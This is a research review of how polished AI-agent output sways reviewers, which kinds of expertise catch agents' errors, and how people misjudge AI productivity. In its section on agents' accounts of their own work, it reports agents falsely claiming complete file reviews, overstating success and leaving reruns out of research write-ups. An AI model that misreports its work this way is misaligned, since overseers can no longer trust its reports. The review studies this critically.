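The agent's report was clear and thorough, and the owner of the bookmarks found it convincing. Clear writing is easy to take in, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. People tend to believe what they can process easily, but a false sentence can also be easy to read.

In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that people rated plausible statements as more likely to be true after seeing them several times over some weeks. Reber and Schwarz (1999) printed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background, and people judged the easy ones true more often. The colours had no bearing on whether the statements were true, so ease of reading must have affected people's judgment. However, these were trivia statements, and many participants probably had little else to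 base their answers on.

### When polish is a good sign

People can sensibly rely on how easily they process information. Hertwig and colleagues (2008) studied people who judge which of two cities is larger by which name they recognise faster. This often works, because people hear more about large cities. Polish could similarly signal correctness when people did all the writing, because a tidy report took time, and someone who took that time had often checked the figures too.

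*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined how language models changed the value of tailored proposals on Freelancer.com, where people bid for coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Before language models were common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a freelancer as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and freelancers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a freelancer would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

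The same reasoning applies to polish, though polish isn't quite the same as tailoring. An agent can write neat headings and clean grammar as easily for a wrong analysis as for a right one. The following figures are invented to illustrate how this affects a reviewer's judgment. In both cases, 80% of the work is sound.

| | Work by people | Work by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sound work that looks polished | 90% | 98% |
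| Faulty work that looks polished | 30% | 97% |
| Chance that polished work is sound | 92% | 80% |

Seeing that a person's work is polished raises the chance that it is sound from 80% to 92%, while for the agent's work the chance stays at 80%. A reviewer who accepts the agent's polished work will still be right 80% of the time, but only because the agent's work is usually sound.

Polish misleads a reviewer if it raises her confidence and is about as common in faulty work as in sound work. Researchers can test whether it raises confidence by giving people the same answers, right and wrong, in plainer and more polished versions. How common it is in faulty work depends on what agents deliver, and some features of polish may be as common there as in sound work while others are not. *What Wins a Vote?*, a 2026 paper on a French site where people compare AI answers, points out that a long answer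 may be long because it is complete. Discounting length would then discard information about quality.

### Length, tone and explanations

The clearest evidence on length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), in which 301 participants estimated the chance that an AI's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. In the main test, with 179 participants, the researchers kept each answer the same but varied the text around it. The wording indicated that the AI was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and the answer came with no explanation, a short one of about 24 to 34 words, or a long one of about 64 to 115.

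Steyvers and colleagues found that people were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

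This meets the first condition for length, and for these answers it nearly meets the second. However, the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and most participants knew little about the exam subjects. A reviewer who can run the work, or who knows what it should contain, has more evidence for judging whether it is correct.

Longer text might also give a careful reader more chances to find a mistake. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge an AI's answers to reasoning questions. The professionals had an estimated 25% chance of rejecting a wrong answer when it was short, 54% when it was medium-length and 31% when it was long. But the researchers did not give people the same answer at different lengths. Only seven answers were wrong, so each length had two or three of them, and the medium ones may have contained more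 obvious mistakes.

A more confident tone isn't always more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed their beliefs most. Very confident responses also moved people towards the AI's view, but led fewer of them to switch sides. The detailed responses had more facts, statistics and named sources, so people weren't necessarily wrong to be persuaded by them.

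In two studies, explanations raised people's confidence, but their effect on accuracy was small and mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a hard question alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and then an explanation of it. The prediction raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left their confidence almost unchanged. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy fell to 48.8%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a larger rise in confidence among 28 people who tried to predict GPT-4's answers. With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

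In both studies the explanations came in a later round, so people may have grown more confident partly because they were more used to the task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) avoided this problem by comparing separate groups, and it found that explanations had no effect on confidence. People's confidence averaged 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.70 or 5.78 with one, depending on the type of explanation. Confidence did vary with the AI's stated certainty, averaging about 5.9 when the AI expressed high certainty and 5.6 when it expressed low certainty. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found no evidence that the style of an explanation changed how closely people's confidence matched their accuracy. So explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate, but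 they don't do so reliably.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, prepared short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were true, and others contained fabrications, such as a Chinese "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. The fabricated summaries matched the true ones in length and tone. Eighty-one people without expert knowledge of the topics each rated the truthfulness of one summary, with no label or other sign of its reliability. The fabricated summaries averaged 6.28 out of 10 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant had judged by "how the text was worded and flowed."

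Zhang and colleagues conclude that fluent writing misled their readers, but all the summaries were fluent. To show that fluency was responsible, they would also have had to test the same fabrications in clumsy prose. The topics differed too. The unlabelled true summaries were always about quantum computing, which may be harder to believe, and the fabricated ones were about silk or matcha. No comparable experiments seem to exist yet with longer reports, slides or charts made by agents.

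### Code that looks finished

Code looks polished when it has descriptive names, a consistent layout and helpful comments. A programmer who bothered with these had probably also thought about what the code should do, but agents now add them routinely. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether this polish makes reviewers miss bugs. Such a test would plant the same bug in tidy and untidy versions of a program and compare how many reviewers find it.

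Comments can mislead because they describe what the code is supposed to do but don't affect what it does. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier study by Ferdowsi and colleagues in which a participant relied on a comment describing behaviour that the code did not have. Even an accurate comment can make code seem clearer without helping the reader understand it, since a reader can follow the comments without working through the code.

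Passing tests are better evidence of correctness than tidy names, because tests run the code. But the results look much the same whether the tests cover the difficult cases or only the easy ones. This may be partly why the people who missed defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were usually still confident. A reviewer has to read what the tests check to know how strong that evidence is.

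### The agent's account of its own work

An agent's report is often the most polished part of what it delivers. Yang and colleagues examined 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted to after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, sometimes after making real edits and passing real checks. Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

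In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on jobs that required reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a review of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's memory, and the prompt asked the agent to describe how it had scoped its review. The researchers then checked the agent's records and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

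| What happened | Reviews |
|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 (32%) |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13%) |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) |

An agent's claim to have read everything was therefore weak evidence that it had. Even if every agent that opened all the files had claimed a complete review, false claims would have outnumbered true ones by 409 to 366. The agents that made false claims also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that opened every file, presumably because they had read less. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are far more capable than those in most of the user studies.

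A report can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave the same two models 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and asked each to invent a better way to train language models. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from a recent method developed by humans, after adjusting for speed. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

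Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups gave detailed accounts of mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye say this wasn't directly untrue, but it forced researchers to check every result. This was a single research task, so it doesn't show how often agents inflate their results elsewhere.

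*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions of their code changes on GitHub generally matched the edits closely in meaning. But a description can match the edits and still be wrong about their effect, as in Yang and colleagues' case of the missing database tables.

Reviewers may well rely on pull request descriptions. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research in which pull requests with better descriptions were accepted more often, though that could also be because careful developers write both better descriptions and better code. None of the studies of agents' reports measured how often readers believed a false report when they had no other reason to doubt it.

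### Workslop

When someone passes polished but empty AI output to a colleague, the colleague has to work out what is missing. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab call such output "workslop" and surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers about it. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% had received some in the previous month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that respondents judged 15.4% of the work they received to be workslop, that each incident took them nearly two hours, and that 53% admitted sending it at least sometimes.

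BetterUp's own lab produced this research, and the company sells professional training and coaching (Fortune, 2025), so it may benefit if employers worry about how their staff use AI. Its estimate that workslop costs a company of 10,000 people $9 million a year was made by multiplying workers' own guesses about their lost time. Respondents also had to guess whether AI had produced the work, so some of what they attributed to AI may have been ordinary bad work by people.

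The survey is better evidence that workslop annoys people than that it deceives them. People could report workslop only if they had noticed that it lacked substance, so the survey leaves out any that they mistook for good work and never questioned. The true share could therefore be higher than 15.4%, or lower if respondents were too quick to blame AI.

### Warnings and expressed uncertainty

General warnings about AI seem to do little to help a reviewer judge a specific piece of work. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which warnings that AI makes mistakes lowered people's overall trust in it but did not stop them relying on particular misleading articles. They also cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi (2024) in which readers judged headlines labelled as AI-generated to be less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by people.

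In their experiment, Zhang and colleagues put a "Made with AI" banner on some summaries and gave others a panel showing how many claims had support from sources.

| What came with the summary | Fabricated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Panel showing supported claims | 3.93 | 8.08 |

People rated the true summaries higher with the banner than without it, so these figures don't support Zhang and colleagues' description of the banner as a blunt warning that makes people discount accurate text. The topics differed between the conditions here too, so the size of any effect is uncertain.

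The panel worked best, but the researchers had set its scores by hand so that they were always right. In their test on 200 AI answers, the software meant to produce such scores did little better than chance at separating false answers from the rest. A panel based on that software might make false answers look as reassuring as true ones.

Expressed uncertainty has more promise. People in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were less confident when the AI wrote that it was not sure. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the probability the model assigned to its answer, people were better at telling which answers were right. They still did not answer more exam questions correctly, perhaps because recognising a doubtful answer doesn't supply a better one. A reviewer who can investigate further or send the work back would have more use for the warning.

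Hedged wording can help users only if the agent expresses doubt in the right places. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested reported skipping files in only 152 of 774 incomplete reviews, although their own records showed which files they had opened. A detector like the one Yang and colleagues built would probably help more in such cases than asking the agent to sound less sure.

Reviewers' incentives matter too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received wrong advice from an AI gave more wrong answers, felt more confident and rarely admitted that they didn't know. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. Payment corrected only part of the problem, but its effect suggests that some people who could question a fluent answer accept it because they have little reason not to.

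## How the reviewer's expertise changes what is caught

A reviewer who is willing to question a fluent answer also needs to know enough to find its errors. That knowledge might be of the subject, the particular codebase or dataset, or the ways AI systems tend to fail.

| Fault | Who should notice it |
|---|---|
| The form refuses one-day tournaments | Someone who organises tournaments |
| It saves dates in a different format from the rest of the site | Someone who maintains the site |
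| The agent reports testing the save button but never did | Someone who has often seen agents make such claims |

The tournament organiser and the code maintainer may each have no experience in the other's field. Few researchers seem to have given the same agent-written work to experts and novices, so most of the evidence on what each kind of knowledge adds is indirect.

### General programming skill

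The students in the web game study took a 12-question quiz on web programming before they started. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users' scores did not predict how well their first game met the requirements, because almost all of their games did well. The scores did predict how well these students understood their code. Among chatbot users, the scores predicted both. A teacher who saw only the finished games could therefore have told little about which agent users understood their code.

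Quiz scores also did not predict how well agent users extended their games afterwards. Balepur and colleagues suggest that experts and novices may struggle similarly once the agent is gone, but with 27 agent users, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the experts.

The bug hunt measured error-finding more directly. Participants rated their general coding proficiency from 1 to 5. Oertel and colleagues found that each extra point was associated with 37% less time per mutation found, while each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more.

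The 5% figure does not establish that experience makes people worse at finding bugs. It applies to people who gave themselves the same proficiency rating, and a professional with 15 years of experience who rates herself no higher than a student may now mostly manage others. By the same estimates, a person with ten more years of experience and one more point of proficiency would take about 5% longer per mutation overall, which is practically no difference. The measure also divides time by mutations found, so a person who checks everything twice looks slow even if she misses nothing.

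The result was not very stable either. In a second model, which left out the unseen code and accounted for how well people thought they understood their solutions, the effect of experience shrank to about 3% a year and was no longer statistically significant. The study used a convenience sample of 35 people, and each piece of code was a single method. Experienced developers may be most useful for seeing how a change in one part of a large system affects another, which the study couldn't test using single methods.

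In another experiment, more experienced programmers produced somewhat more secure code. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers from a freelancing site build a small web application with user accounts. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third used the paid version, and a third used no AI. Among the 138 working submissions, the correlation between programming experience and security was only 0.2. The regression table gives 23% higher odds of avoiding a weakness for each standard deviation of experience (about five years), although another passage in the paper gives 43%.

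Developers with security experience scored no higher on average than those without it (1.95 out of 5 compared with 2.20), and the difference could be due to chance. A single course counted as security experience, so the category was very broad.

The table shows the share of submissions with each weakness.

| Weakness | No AI | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords stored insecurely | 40% | 19% |
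| Text typed into a form can run as a database command | 21% | 10.5% |
| Text typed into a form can run as code in a visitor's browser | 79% | 75.5% |
| Input not properly checked | 83% | 84% |
| Another site can send requests in a user's name | 96% | 94.5% |

These figures describe what people submitted, so they can't show which weaknesses someone noticed and fixed before then. But nearly everyone left out protection against forged requests, even though the instructions told them to pay attention to security. Jost and colleagues don't break the weaknesses down by experience, so it isn't clear which ones more experienced programmers avoided.

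### Knowing the subject

People who know a subject can still miss false or incomplete claims about it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI analyses of a television company's sales. The participants had no professional programming or data science experience and read plain-language descriptions of what the AI had done. Each task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus.

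One analysis of sudden peaks in sales did not consider holidays. Most participants missed the omission, although anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales. In another task, the AI had to add variables that might help predict sales, and no participant named one that it had missed. Virk and Liu conclude that the participants struggled to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting.

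The way the AI presented its answer made some difference to what participants noticed. When the AI was asked how sales would change with a price between $800 and $1,200, it tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey with new participants, eight of nine noticed a similar flaw when the answer was split into steps, but only four of nine did when each step also listed alternative methods. Professional experience did not explain why some people evaluated the alternatives better than others. The groups were small and the model, Llama 3.1, is old, but the difficulty probably isn't specific to that model.

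Subject knowledge may help most with errors that depend on how several facts fit together. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) compared how well two doctors and several AI models found errors in medical texts. Both doctors did well on errors in managing a patient's care, which the models were worst at catching. The doctors and the models did best on errors in diagnosis, treatment and drugs, where the wording tends to be more regular. This is weak evidence because only two doctors took part, and the texts were not an agent's finished work.

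In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts assessed AI answers to questions about scholarly papers. Some caught answers that mixed up technical concepts or got basic principles wrong. Five worried that plausible but false statements would mislead non-experts. This seems likely, but it is the experts' prediction rather than a measurement.

### What the original authors saw

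The reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) knew their subject unusually well because they had spent months on the same questions as the agents. The researchers took one question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing time. They then asked people who had written the original papers to review the agents' papers as they would for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

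The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 1 and 2 out of 6.

One paper was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because new data differ from the data it was given. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example". A careful reader from another field could have made the same objection.

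Such a reader would probably have missed Nguyen's other main objection. The agent proposed a method that used only the model's predictions, and reported that it beat two leading competitors. It described the method in two conflicting ways. Nguyen recognised one description as a method from an earlier paper, and the other as part of a method from another paper. Nguyen also knew that the code for one of the competitors was public, and asked why the agent had written its own version. If that version was worse than the original, beating it would be little evidence that the agent's method was better than the competitor.

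In the other paper, the agent investigated whether changes to a language model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can control its personality. It trained models to have traits such as formality or cheerfulness. Its reviewer, David Africa, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand, and that its results did not hold up when it tried ten. To measure a trait, the agent mostly counted words typical of it, after training the model on text full of those words, so a model could score well by learning little more than vocabulary. Africa also noted that the agent had not included a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions, which would have shown how much any training changes the weights.

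Africa could also tell which result was valuable. Earlier research had found that training models on a narrow set of harmful answers made them misbehave much more widely. The agent found that a model could take on the style of such answers without the bad behaviour, and Africa knew of no published paper with that finding. A general reader might have overlooked it because the model did not misbehave.

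An AI reviewer that the agents consulted had listed many of the flaws the experts found, including the hand-picked traits and the leap from a few failed signals to a general claim. But it listed them alongside many minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. It also tended to rate the papers as weak rejects, a milder judgment than the experts gave. The experts' contribution was, in part, to identify which flaws were fatal.

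With only two papers, Kirgis and colleagues can't show how often this happens. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Africa said in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which an independent reviewer might not have held against it. The more specific objections, such as those about the earlier papers and the missing comparison, don't depend on the reviewers preferring their own approach.

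### Knowing the codebase

A maintainer should notice when a change works but doesn't belong in the project. The evaluation organisation METR tested something close to this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes, most of which had passed automated tests, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. After METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

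The reviewers in METR's study objected to changes for three main reasons: poor code quality, which included ignoring the project's standards; breaking other code; and not properly solving the problem. Knowing the project should help most in catching the first two. But METR had no comparison group of outside programmers, so we don't know how many of these problems competent outsiders would have found.

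Maintainers also disagree about which changes to accept. When METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so some of their objections to the agents' work were probably matters of taste. The agents also had no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest model dated from 2025.

The bug hunt is better evidence that familiarity helps, because the same people found a smaller share of the mutations in code they had never seen than in code they had written or produced with a chat assistant. But it only tested familiarity with one method, and a maintainer knows much more than that about a project.

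### Knowing how AI fails

The studies so far show little sign that experience with AI teaches people which mistakes to expect. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched 14 professional developers work with Google's agent Gemini CLI on tasks that had security risks but didn't mention them. Only two developers found one of these risks. One saw that a new function for editing profiles accepted any user ID sent with a request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other had not thought of an attack that could overload the service, but learned about it through a habit of asking the agent whether any security concerns remained.

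Of the six developers who had started work before AI tools were common, one uncovered a problem. So did one of the four who started as the tools spread, but none of the four who had used them throughout their careers did. Bappy and colleagues conclude that specific security knowledge and habits matter more than seniority or familiarity with AI. They may be right, but two successes are too few to rule out either factor, and nobody in the study had more than five years' experience.

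Oertel and colleagues also asked participants to rate their proficiency with language models for coding. This rating made no clear difference across all the code. In an exploratory analysis of chat-assisted code only, each extra point was associated with roughly 35% more time per mutation. The rating partly reflected how often people used such tools, so it may measure their habits more than their ability to recognise an AI's mistakes.

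Even specialists can expect the wrong failures. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy to predict what the agents would do. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve, and seven expected it to report results selectively. The agents solved all but one of their technical problems, and Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. A reviewer guided by those predictions might have spent hours looking for cherry-picked results in papers whose main problem was weak experiments. Knowledge of how agents fail also goes out of date with every new model.

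### Where expertise runs out

In the study by Jost and colleagues, developers who felt more capable of writing secure software did not write more secure software, so confidence is a poor measure of expertise. Knowing the limits of one's expertise doesn't necessarily lead to caution, either. One participant trusted Gemini's code because they could not tell whether it was insecure.

Experts also need time to use what they know. Bappy and colleagues argue that developers used to think about security while writing code and now leave it until review, where it competes with deadlines. None of the 14 developers in their study mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had all just discussed it in an interview. One said that with AI tools, security considerations "take a backseat in my head". Another was happy with the agent's output in the study but said he would not be in his job.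 He might check more carefully at work, where mistakes have consequences, but he would also have less time.

Delegated work often spans several specialties, and an expert in one may not check the others. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One AI reviewer found an apparent fault in a paper's code that could make the paper's core data wrong. The scientist assessing that review commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code. Some scientists assessed claims about code without going through all of the code, and one used Claude Code to check several such claims. That may well be a good way to check, but the scientist's own expertise then adds little to that part of the assessment.

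Reviewers from the same field can also disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Some of this disagreement may arise because some conference reviewers are inexperienced or don't specialise in the paper's topic, and because NeurIPS doesn't ask them to verify every line.

### Matching reviewers to risks

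Because seniority is an uncertain guide, it makes more sense to consider what could go wrong and who would recognise it. For the tournament form, an organiser could enter several real tournaments, including a one-day tournament and one whose name is already in use. The maintainer could read the diff for changes to shared code, and someone who knows web security could test whether one organiser can edit another's entry. A person or a program could compare the agent's report with its records. One developer may be able to do all of this. A throwaway page doesn't need all of these checks.

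Subject experts need to see the work in a form they can judge. Some of Virk and Liu's participants wanted graphs and concrete results instead of statistical measures. A marketing manager who sees the sales peaks on a calendar may immediately think of holidays, even if she missed them when reading a description of the method. A statistician can check the method separately.

A specialist reviewing research would use her time well by answering narrow questions, such as whether someone has already published the method, which comparison is missing, and which flaws would change the conclusion. An AI reviewer could supply a first list of flaws for her to rank. It is probably safer for her to note her own concerns before reading that list, because it may omit an earlier paper that only she knows about.

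Nobody seems to have tested whether assigning reviewers this way catches more mistakes than giving the whole delivery to one experienced person. It would cost more, so it suits work where a missed mistake is expensive. If nobody available knows enough to judge part of the work, it is better to record that part as unchecked than to let a general approval cover it.

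## How people misjudge the speed and quality of AI-assisted work

People who hand work to an AI can badly misjudge how much time it saved. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers earned $150 an hour for tasks in open-source projects they already contributed to. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

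Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they used Cursor's agent on 55% of those tasks.

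Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The models in this trial were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date. The developers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time still needs explaining, and "felt like 80" is only shorthand for it. The trial measured the slowdown from the times developers logged for each task, and screen recordings gave nearly the same result. So the developers knew roughly how long they had worked, but misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI. A developer who logged 119 minutes and believed that AI had saved 20% must have thought the task would otherwise have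 taken about 149.

The developers had little chance to learn from experience how AI affected their speed. Each completed only about 15 tasks, of very different lengths, and nobody did the same task twice. Even with all 246 tasks, Becker and colleagues could say only that the slowdown was probably between 2% and 39%. The developers seem to have mostly kept the opinion they started with.

People can also underestimate the benefit. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers built a simple web server as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot. The Copilot users were about 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The guesses in the two trials, 20% and 35%, were much closer together than the real effects. People may have been reporting a general impression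 that AI helps, though two trials can't establish this.

Still, optimism seems more common. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found that perceived effects on productivity were more consistently positive than objectively measured ones.

### Estimates since the first trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it published the raw results and explained why it was changing the design (METR, 2026).

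| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. Cutting pay to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

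METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, tasks that the researchers choose, and a design in which each developer uses AI for everything or nothing.

Agents also made time harder to log, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it difficult to say how long the first task had taken them. Developers in the first trial knew how long they had worked, but someone supervising several agents may not. The February update doesn't report the average time developers thought they had saved, so we can't tell whether their beliefs had become more accurate.

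Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents reported a median gain of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

People can honestly report both a large speedup from AI and a smaller gain in useful work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data in half an hour, when it would have taken her two days by hand. AI made the job much faster, but if she would never have spent two days on a dashboard, she hasn't gained two days of useful work.

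Respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the first trial measured a slowdown at around that time. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so the results don't contradict each other. There are other reasons to doubt the answers. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had given at least two estimates of tenfold gains or more. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because knowing about the first trial made them more realistic, or too cautious.

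METR (2026) estimated how much faster seven staff members worked with the agent Claude Code, using 5,305 of their transcripts from January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and the researcher divided this by the time each person had spent. The resulting speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Several staff members also gave their own estimates, which were all lower than the calculated ones.

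That doesn't mean they underestimated their gains, because the language model usually predicted longer times than people did, and nobody would have done some of the tasks without AI. In a small sample from one staff member, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time. METR treats the calculated figures as a rough upper limit. Nobody has a good measurement yet of how much time current agents save, so nobody can say how far people's beliefs are from the truth.

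### Why the work can seem faster

Work that takes less effort may seem to take less time. One developer in the first trial said that using AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) suggests that AI-assisted work may feel easy partly because people are less mentally engaged, rather than because they are more efficient. However, in the brain recordings by Schutz and colleagues, mental load appeared higher with an agent than with a chat assistant.

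If the work does feel easier with AI, some people might sensibly prefer 119 easy minutes to 100 hard ones. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudging its speed was the only reason. Many developers are satisfied with a tool that they say saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with it, though around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week.

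People may also forget to count the time they spend waiting for the AI and checking its output. In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues analysed, developers who could use AI spent about 4% of their time waiting and 9% reviewing and cleaning up what it produced. Together, that is about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task, so forgetting all of it would make the task seem about 104 minutes long. That would hide most of the slowdown, but it wouldn't make the task seem as short as 80 minutes.

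People might also overlook the time they lose to failed attempts. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the code and starting again by hand. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), one participant said that boring mechanical tasks took "10x less effort", while others said they lost time prompting repeatedly without making progress. If people remember the successes more easily, they will overestimate how much AI helps overall, though neither study tested this.

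Finally, AI quickly produces visible results. A developer who sees a finished-looking form after three minutes may feel the job is nearly done, when most of the remaining work is in testing and fixing it. In the first trial, developers wrote about 47% more code with AI for each hour they had expected a task to take without it, although this could be due to chance. The extra code may have made them feel more productive even though the tasks took longer.

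### Code written and software released

The amount of code people produce is a poor guide to how much software they finish. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately.

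Developers made about 40% more commits (saved sets of changes) with autocomplete alone. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own raised it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. The agents that work alongside developers increased lines of code by 741%, but pull requests by only 65% and releases by only 20%.

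The figure for releases doesn't include any effect from agents that work on their own. The researchers didn't estimate one because these agents can't release software directly, according to Eastwood's MIT Sloan School of Management article *AI boosts worker productivity*.

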